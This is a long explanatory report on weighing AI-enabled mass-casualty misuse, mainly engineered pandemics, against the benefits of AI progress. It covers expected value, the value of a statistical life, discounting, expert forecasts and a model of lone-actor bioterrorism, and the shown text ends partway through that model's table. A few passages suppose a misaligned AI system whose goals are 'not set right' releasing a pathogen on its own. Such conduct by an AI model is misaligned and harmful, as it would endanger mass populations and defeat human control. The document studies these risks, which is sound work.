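# Weighing the risk of AI-enabled mass-casualty misuse against the benefits of AI progress

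## The two sides of the comparison and how they are measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The abilities that may let them speed up medical progress and raise incomes may also help a person, a group or a state start a pandemic or cripple a country's computer networks. A government considering a halt to larger models, or a company about to release one, therefore has to judge whether the harm that frontier AI adds through deliberate misuse exceeds the benefits of continued progress. The harms and benefits are both uncertain and are measured in different units, so comparing them requires a way to handle probabilities and a common scale.

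### Expected value and added risk

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an event would kill 1 million people, and AI raises its annual probability by 1 percentage point. The expected toll rises by 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the added risk is equal to 10,000 certain deaths every year, even though in most years nobody would die from the event. Some people reject that equivalence, but the figure is a natural place to start.

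Changes in risk are measured in percentage points here because the same relative increase can mean very different numbers of deaths. For an attack that would kill one million people, doubling the annual chance from 1% to 2% raises expected deaths by 10,000, while doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% raises them by only 100. A decision-maker therefore learns little from a claim that AI doubles the danger without knowing the baseline risk, which is the annual probability of the harm without the AI capability in question. The added risk is the annual probability with the capability minus that baseline. Only the added risk counts against AI, since people would still attempt attacks without it.

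Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with non-AI tools such as search engines and textbooks. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a test of virology knowledge on which several AI models outscored human experts as a sign that models could assist novices. This is evidence about uplift, but estimating deaths also requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would fail at steps where AI doesn't help, and how well vaccines and other defenses would work.

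Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause very many deaths. Researchers have set the threshold for "very many" anywhere from 50 deaths to 10% of humanity, which differ by a factor of about 16 million. A threshold of "at least 1 million deaths" covers both events that kill 1 million people and events that kill 500 million, so the average death toll may be far above the threshold.

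### Lives, life-years and money

Deaths are the simplest unit, but counting them gives the same weight to a child who dies in a pandemic and a 90-year-old whose heart attack a new drug would have delayed by a year. Life-years measure the time lost or gained instead. A 1% annual chance of an attack that kills 1 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the victims would have lived another 40 years on average, that is 400,000 life-years, or about 26 minutes per person per year across eight billion people. A medical advance that gave everyone alive one extra day would add about 22 million life-years, as many as this risk would take in 55 years. The result depends heavily on severity, though. If the attack killed 10% of humanity instead, the same 1% chance would take about two weeks of life per person per year.

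Neither unit measures income. Progress may make people richer, and a cyberattack may destroy a great deal of wealth while killing few people, so the comparison needs an exchange rate between money and the risk of death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a person will pay to reduce their risk of death, divided by the reduction in risk. Suppose that 100 people each face a 1% risk of death and would each pay $100,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the $10 million customary in US policy and calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death.

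Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) explain in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of death. It does not mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million, or that a government thinks a person is worth that much. Economists infer the rate from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, or from surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a little more safety. The US figures imply that an average American would pay just under $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

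A 1% risk is a hundred times larger than that, which makes the extrapolation less reliable. In theory, the amount people will pay rises roughly in proportion to the risk, as long as the payment is small relative to their income. But at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones replies that one year's income is the wrong comparison because the money buys the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. That is a fair point, but it isn't evidence of how people behave at such stakes. Robinson and colleagues reviewed research from low- and middle-income countries and found ten surveys that tested whether people would pay more for a larger cut in risk. In six of them people would, but the increase was often less than proportional. The $10 million figure is much better supported for road safety than for catastrophes.

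It is also slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The dollar value cancels out if AI's harms and benefits both consist of deaths caused or prevented, but it matters when someone compares deaths with income.

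### Whose value of life?

Most victims of a global pandemic would not be American, and poorer people pay less for safety because they need the money for other things. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, reviewed 277 studies in *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) and put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. Its chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world, in 2022 dollars. The choice of VSL changes the price of the same 10,000 expected deaths by more than a factor of ten.

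| Value of a statistical life | Where it comes from | 10,000 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation, base year 2025 | $142 billion |
| $10 million | Jones | $100 billion |
| $8.5 million | OECD, United States | $85 billion |
| $2.7 million | OECD, world | $27 billion |
| About $1 million | OECD, low- and middle-income countries | $10 billion |

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to a Stanford article on Jones's work (Gilson, 2026). Using the world figure, a rise of less than 0.1% in US income would offset 10,000 deaths spread across the world. Using the $10 million figure, the rise would have to be about 0.3%.

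Direct evidence on what poorer people would pay is thin. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 usable studies, from 15 countries, none of which is still a low-income country. Analysts mostly start from a rich country's figure and scale it down:

value abroad = US value × (income abroad ÷ US income)^e

The exponent *e*, the income elasticity, sets how steeply the value falls as income falls. For a country with an income of $5,000 per person, an exponent of 1 gives $800,000, while an exponent of 1.5 gives $240,000. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, put the average at $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest, a ratio of 60 to 1.

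Assigning a lower value to deaths in poorer countries is a reasonable description of what people there can afford to pay, but it is hard to accept as a rule for deciding whose deaths count in a worldwide catastrophe. The poor did not choose the risk and may see little of the income from AI progress. The OECD recommends separate national values by default but allows that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries, such as those on air pollution and climate change. An engineered pandemic crosses borders at least as easily. An analyst has to apply the same value to both sides of the comparison, so a low value for a death in Malawi also applies to each death that a malaria cure would prevent there.

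Whether to adjust for age is also disputed. To price a life-year, Robinson and colleagues divide the value of a statistical life by the number of years an average adult has left, so $900,000 divided by 30 years gives $30,000 per life-year. Under this method, a young victim counts for more than an old one because the young victim had more years left. The OECD advises against any adjustment for age, partly because the evidence is weak and partly because the practice is controversial. The choice affects this comparison because a pandemic could kill young people, while much of the benefit from medicine may go to old people.

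### A harm now and a cure in 2050

Misuse could happen this year, while many of the hoped-for cures are decades away. Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives, and the usual reasons for doing so apply differently to money and to health.

*Discounting* (2026), guidance from Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year. Of this, 0.5 points reflect impatience and 1 point covers catastrophes and other risks that an ordinary appraisal leaves out. The remaining 2 points reflect growth, because people in the future will be richer and an extra pound will mean less to them. The Treasury drops those 2 points for health and uses 1.5%, since an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. Counting from 2026, a pound in 2050 is worth 44 pence today, while a life-year in 2050 is worth 0.70 of a life-year now. To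 balance 10,000 deaths this year, a cure would have to prevent about 14,300 deaths in 2050 at the health rate, or about 22,800 at the standard rate.

When analysts convert lives into money, the OECD recommends that they increase the value of a statistical life in step with real income per person. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 3.5%, a life saved in 2050 counts for about 70% as much as one saved today, almost the same as under the health rate. If the analyst instead holds the value at $10 million and discounts at 3.5%, it counts for only 44%, a mistake that undervalues the cure by more than a third.

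Some would not discount life-years at all. Robinson and colleagues point out that a person can move money through time by saving or borrowing, but cannot necessarily do the same with years of life. In the studies they cite, some people gave their own later years less weight than nearer ones, some gave them the same weight, and some gave them more.

Governments also disagree about the discount rate. The United States moved to a uniform 2% in 2023, from 7% for investment and 3% for consumption, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office withdrew that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A dollar in 2050 counts as 62 cents at a 2% rate and 20 cents at 7%.

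The British Treasury also commissioned an outside review of its discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend a rate of 3% for nearly everything, including health, but 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that help most when society is doing worst. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. At these rates, an ordinary benefit of fixed money value in 2050 keeps 49% of its weight, while a catastrophe averted in the same year keeps 70%. WDEZ reported that the Treasury has since said it will cut its standard rate to 3%. If the reasoning behind the lower rate is right, applying a single discount rate to both the benefits and the harms of AI understates the harms.

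### Compared with what?

An expected value is hard to interpret without a stated alternative. If the alternative is a pause, developers would stop building more capable frontier models, but people would keep using the existing ones. Any uplift that today's models give to attackers would therefore remain, and is part of the baseline. A pause could prevent only the additional risk from future models, and would forgo only their additional benefits.

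Slower progress would mostly delay the benefits of AI. If a cure arrives in 2052 instead of 2050, patients who needed it in those two years lose out, but later patients still benefit. Another option is to continue progress with targeted safeguards, such as protected models and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, argues that reducing misuse need not mean stopping AI development, provided that safeguards keep pace with capabilities. So even if progress without safeguards turned out worse than a pause, progress with safeguards might be better than both.

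Misuse is a recurring hazard because each year new people might use a dangerous capability that remains within reach. An added risk of 1 percentage point a year, held constant for 24 years, gives about a 21% chance of at least one extra event and 240,000 expected deaths before discounting. Real risk would not stay constant, since better vaccines would lower it and more capable models might raise it. Some economic models, including Jones's, instead treat AI catastrophe as a one-time risk that either strikes at the end of a period of about ten years or never does. Analysts have to convert an annual figure before using it in such a model.

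### Misuse and loss of control

Many published estimates of AI risk cover more than misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as a system failing or operating outside its intended limits.

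A terrorist group could release an engineered virus designed with a model's help, or an AI system with goals that nobody intended could release the same virus itself. A survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours quotes listed these dangers as separate scenarios. In one, AI lets "dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, and in another, a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe. Respondents to other surveys estimate only the chance that AI leads to human extinction, and each decides which dangers to count without reporting the choice. Jones describes both dangers but uses one overall probability in his model.

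Whether to use an estimate that combines the two dangers depends on the decision. A pause would hold back both, so someone deciding on a pause needs the total. Someone asking whether misuse alone outweighs the benefits of progress, or what DNA screening is worth, would overstate the risk from misuse by using the total. Types of misuse also overlap. 80,000 Hours considers cyberattacks unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by themselves, but notes that an attacker could use one to obtain the information needed for a biological weapon. An analyst who adds a cyber estimate to a biological one may count the deaths from such an attack twice.

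## Expert and forecaster estimates of AI-enabled pandemic risk

Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so analysts cannot use past cases to estimate how much AI raises the risk. They rely mostly on elicitation, a structured survey that asks people for probabilities. The respondents are usually subject experts or superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

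### The 2025 biorisk study

The most direct attempt to estimate this risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments. According to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could do.

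In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. The difference is 1.2 percentage points a year, or about one extra epidemic every 83 years. Some other assumed AI capabilities raised the forecasts by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

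The median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, expected AI to reach that score only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, two months after the survey closed, in a test by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The institute thinks models have probably also passed another of the thresholds, on long-form questions about biological threats. Most of the experts held doctorates, commonly in biology or medicine, and that training would not make them good at predicting AI.

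Taken literally, the study now implies an annual risk of 1.5%, because the condition has come true. But the forecasts are too inconsistent to be taken that literally. When the institute asked respondents to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize an influenza virus, the median expert's forecast was 1.25%, which fell back to 0.4% with safeguards. A demonstrated ability to make a virus should be more alarming than a good score on a written test, yet the forecast was slightly lower. The difference may be noise.

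The 0.3% is also not quite a baseline risk. In its summary memo, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute labels it an unconditional forecast, so it already includes whatever chance respondents gave to AI reaching the threshold. The memo also dates the imagined test result to the first quarter of 2026. Let *p* be the probability that AI gets there by then and *b* the risk if it does not:

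0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *p* is 10%, *b* is about 0.17%, and the added risk is 1.33 points instead of 1.2. If *p* were above 20%, *b* would have to be negative, so nobody could consistently hold both forecasts and also think the result likely. Most respondents expected it years later, which keeps *p* small and the correction modest. (Each person's answers should satisfy the equation, though the medians of a group need not.)

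The bars on the institute's charts show 95% confidence intervals for the median answer, not the range of opinion. They indicate how precisely the median is estimated from 46 people's answers, and can be narrow even when those people disagree strongly. A survey that the institute ran some months later is better evidence of the range of opinion.

### A second survey and a laboratory trial

In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, told the institute about a trial it was running on whether LLMs help novices in a laboratory. The institute recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This event was slightly broader than the one in the earlier study. "Human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as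 well as deliberate releases, so even a perfect forecast of this event would overstate the risk of misuse.

The median was again 0.3%, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, but the 25th percentile was 0.005% and the 75th was 1%. At the current risk, a quarter of the panel thought such an outbreak would happen at most once in 20,000 years, while another quarter thought it would happen at least once in 100 years.

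With a spread of 200 to 1, the choice of average matters. An analyst who trusts every respondent equally and wants an expected value should use the mean, which is higher than the median. With these quartiles, the mean is at least about 0.33%, and a single person who answers 10% adds 0.13 percentage points to the mean of a panel of 77. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median also does not reflect how high the worried minority's estimates are.

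The second 0.3% estimate is odd because AI had already matched the virologists on the test by the time this panel answered, and the earlier panel had forecast that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and some of the later respondents may not have known about o3's score. The earlier respondents, asked to imagine such a score, may also have pictured a more dangerous world than the one that existed when AI achieved it. Anyone who quotes 1.5% as the current expert estimate has to explain why the later panel did not give it.

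*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. Active Site assigned some to use the internet alone and others to use the internet and several LLMs, including some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group. The median forecaster had expected higher rates, 12% and 27% respectively. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

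A written test cannot measure manual skill, knowledge gained only through practice, or whether a novice knows what to ask. Even so, the trial is weak evidence that LLMs are harmless. If the two groups were about equal in size, around five people succeeded in one and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from summer 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

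Three months after the initial survey, the institute showed respondents the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The panel's median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% without. If half of those with LLMs succeeded, it would reach 1.3%, close to the figure in the 2025 study. So respondents think laboratory uplift matters, although a fivefold improvement in novices' success only about doubles their forecast. They expected much lower success rates in the near term, with a median prediction for the LLM group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

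### Larger catastrophes

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be much smaller than COVID-19, which killed millions. The best-known source of estimates for events that could kill a sizable share of humanity is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

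Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that, by the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within a five-year period by 2100. The median biorisk expert gave 10.25%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates grew with the severity of the event. For a pathogen that killed more than 10% of humanity, superforecasters gave 0.8% and biorisk experts 3%. For extinction, they gave 0.01% and 1%, a ratio of 100 to 1.

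The expert figures come from only 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and just seven experts completed the closing survey that asked about the two worst outcomes. The institute recruited partly from people who study existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the experts as representative of the field.

The experts' forecasts also seem inconsistent. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about enormous pandemics, yet their median forecast for the number of biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people through 2050 was zero, for both states and other groups. Superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others, or roughly 0.7% a year in total. Part of the mismatch may arise because an engineered pathogen could escape by accident, and because the pandemic forecasts ran to 2100, with most of that period coming after 2050.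 Williams suggests that some forecasters didn't connect their overall estimates to the ways a pandemic could start, or that experts had in mind routes the tournament left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

The superforecasters attributed about four-fifths of the expected attacks to states, which can hire trained virologists and have less need for a chatbot. An LLM that mainly helps amateurs would therefore affect the smaller part of the risk.

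In their written arguments, most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to create, so that more people could do it. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make one both deadly and contagious enough. Many doubted that anyone would want to, arguing that biological weapons are costly and hard to aim and that attackers have other ways to kill. Others pointed to groups that want to kill indiscriminately, or to states without nuclear weapons that want a deterrent. Better AI models affect ability much more than motive, and the forecasters had little evidence about motive.

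The tournament did not isolate AI's contribution. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, comes closer. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, respondents estimated, for each of two scenarios, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

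In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. By 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%. For 2030, when the scenarios would only just have diverged, they were 0.08% and 1%. The rapid forecasts amount to about 0.2% a year until 2050 and roughly half that afterward, so the median expert seems to expect the danger to ease if no such catastrophe happens in the first decades.

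Optimistic and pessimistic respondents agreed that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid-progress scenario, and roughly 30% in the slow one.

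These figures cover pandemics, loss of control, and wars that AI helps to start, so deliberate biological misuse accounts for an unknown share of the four-point difference between the scenarios in 2050.

### A catastrophe that need not kill anyone

The highest published estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasoning. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon, each rating only the kinds they knew about. Their mean probability of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), falling to 12% if governments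 and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

The one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030 covers much more than mass death. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At $10 million per statistical life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is a hundred times lower than the one for deaths, and a cyberattack could pass it without killing anybody.

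The study's estimates for other risks support this reading. With mitigations, the panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. The experts presumably had financial or some other damage in mind, since it is hard to believe they expected data centers' electricity use to kill a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

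The category also covers many causes, including both states' autonomous weapons and lone actors misusing ordinary AI tools. The 21% works out to about 4.6% a year. If that were the risk of a pandemic, this panel would be rating a million deaths about 15 times as likely as the 2025 biorisk panel rated 100,000 deaths.

Journalists have nonetheless cited the 12% figure in stories about bioweapons. InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026) summarizes in Ukrainian an Axios article on fears about AI and engineered pathogens, and cites the 12% as support. It mentions the $100 billion threshold but wrongly says that the 12% reflects measures already in place. The 12% is for a scenario with further efforts, and the figure for current practice is 21%.

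The separate risks also can't be added up into an overall probability of disaster because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo noted that the researchers never asked how likely the same harms would be from all sources. If AI becomes part of nearly everything, people may attribute disasters to it that would have happened anyway, and the risk it adds can't be calculated without an estimate of the risk from all causes.

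The table converts each forecast to an annual rate on the assumption that risk stays constant over the period. This makes forecasts over different time spans comparable, though they still cover different events.

| Survey | Event | Cause | Period | Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 biorisk study | More than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused epidemic | 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | 0.3%; 1.5% |
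| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Human-caused outbreak, including accidents | 2028 | 0.3%; 0.2% after the trial | 0.3%; 0.2% |
| Williams, 2022 tournament | More than 1% of humanity | Engineered pathogen, with or without AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters 4%; biorisk experts 10.25% | 0.05%; 0.14% |
| Williams, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity | Engineered pathogen, with or without AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.8%; biorisk experts 3% | 0.01%; 0.04% |
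| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | More than 10% of humanity | AI, by any route | By 2050 | Slow 1%; rapid 5% | 0.04%; 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | More than 10% of humanity | AI, by any route | By 2100 | Slow 2%; rapid 10% | 0.03%; 0.14% |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Five years to 2030 | 21%; 12% with mitigations | 4.6%; 2.5% |

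### What a conditional forecast can tell a government

The surveys don't directly measure how much risk a government would prevent with a pause. A respondent who learns that AI has matched top virologists on a test will also infer that the same models are probably good at planning and coding, and perhaps that competing developers are in a hurry. The forecast rises because of the test result and these inferences together. Making a model worse at virology questions would change only one of these factors, so the 1.2-point difference is not the amount of risk the government could remove that way.

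The LEAP scenarios have the same problem on a larger scale. A world with rapid progress by 2030 might also have more rivalry between states, or much better vaccines. The institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress. A government that halted development today would not necessarily produce the slow scenario, because progress in that scenario is slow without anyone forcing it to stop.

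Anchoring may distort the differences too. People who have just estimated 0.3% tend to adjust from that number when given a new assumption, and with thirteen assumptions in a row, they may fall back on answers such as "about double" or "about five times". The starting figure can also influence later studies. The later panel may have arrived at 0.3% independently, but the press had already reported the earlier result. When the institute resurveyed that panel, it showed respondents one another's forecasts along with the trial results. Their answers then moved closer together, which could reflect the trial results or just the influence of the other forecasts.

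### Track records

Probabilities this low make it impractical to wait and see which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and ten years pass without an epidemic. The first gave that outcome a 97% chance and the second 86%, so the evidence favors the first by a factor of only 1.13. It would take nearly 250 epidemic-free years to favor the first by 20 to 1. An epidemic next year would be stronger evidence, favoring the second by 5 to 1.

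Another way to judge forecasters is to score them on questions that resolve sooner. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025.

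The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no change" will score well on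 bioweapons questions until such an event occurs, and will then be completely wrong.

The institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk, though it had hoped to use the first to judge whose views of the second deserve more trust. Short-run accuracy is therefore no reason to adopt either the experts' estimate of 10.25% for an engineered pandemic or the superforecasters' 4%, even though the experts were more accurate about AI progress and the superforecasters about the Active Site trial.

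Forecasters expected AI to take longer to pass tests than it did, and they expected it to help novices more than it did. The first error makes a risk estimate too low and the second makes it too high, but there is no reason to think that they cancel out.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Much of their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), also applies to estimates of pandemic risk. Forecasters can justify a probability to a skeptic by citing similar past events, as car insurers do, or a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has either for extinction by AI, so any estimate is a guess. They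 think a democratic government owes the public a better justification when it imposes burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of models.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate rare risks ten-thousandfold, yet an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better under the usual logarithmic rule. That rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that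 published estimates are probably too high.

This disagreement appeared in another Forecasting Research Institute project, which brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and previously at the institute, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that people who refuse to give a number still act on a belief about how likely the danger is, and that words such as "negligible" only make the belief harder to examine. She also values the way forecasts move. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.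 Russia invaded on February 24. That record is impressive, but the question resolved within weeks and new evidence arrived every day. A forecast of an epidemic in 2028 has neither advantage.

One of Hickman's examples supports her case, perhaps more than she intended, by showing that numerical estimates can expose mistakes that a word like "negligible" would hide. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that attack occurred. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total.

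Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restrictive policies were likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how anyone could be confident of that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI. The criticism seems right. Unreliable probabilities are a reason to prefer policies that work across a wide range of them, but choosing such policies still requires judging how wide the range is.

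The objection is weaker for pandemics than for extinction. Laboratory accidents, past weapons programs and natural outbreaks provide imperfect evidence about an AI-assisted attack, and researchers can test parts of the process directly, as Active Site did. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which past cases to count. Most counted only successful attacks, which left them with a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Including failed attempts would have given them cases to estimate from, but they would have had to guess how many of those attempts AI might have turned into successes.

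Better panels may be hard to assemble, because few people know both AI and biology well and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants wanted to explore using LLMs to simulate the experts. They noted promising results in which the simulated estimates correlated highly with human ones. But human experts disagree so much that agreement with them is a poor test of accuracy, and the workshop did not resolve how to check either kind of estimate against real outcomes.

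## A model that turns AI capability tests into expected deaths

A forecaster who raises an estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% after hearing about a test score is judging all at once how many more people could now make a virus, how many of them would want to use it, and how far it would spread. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates each of these separately and multiplies the results. The report comes from GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, and covers only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one to five people, taking no orders from a state or a terrorist organization, engineer a virus and deliberately release it. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

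### Six numbers

The model is a single product:

expected deaths a year = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four terms separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money to try.

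The AI-assisted version assumes that future models cross two thresholds and that nobody has added safeguards. The first is crossed when a randomized trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The second is crossed when AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges scores 7 out of 9. Arrows in the table mark the values that change.

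| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a working laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

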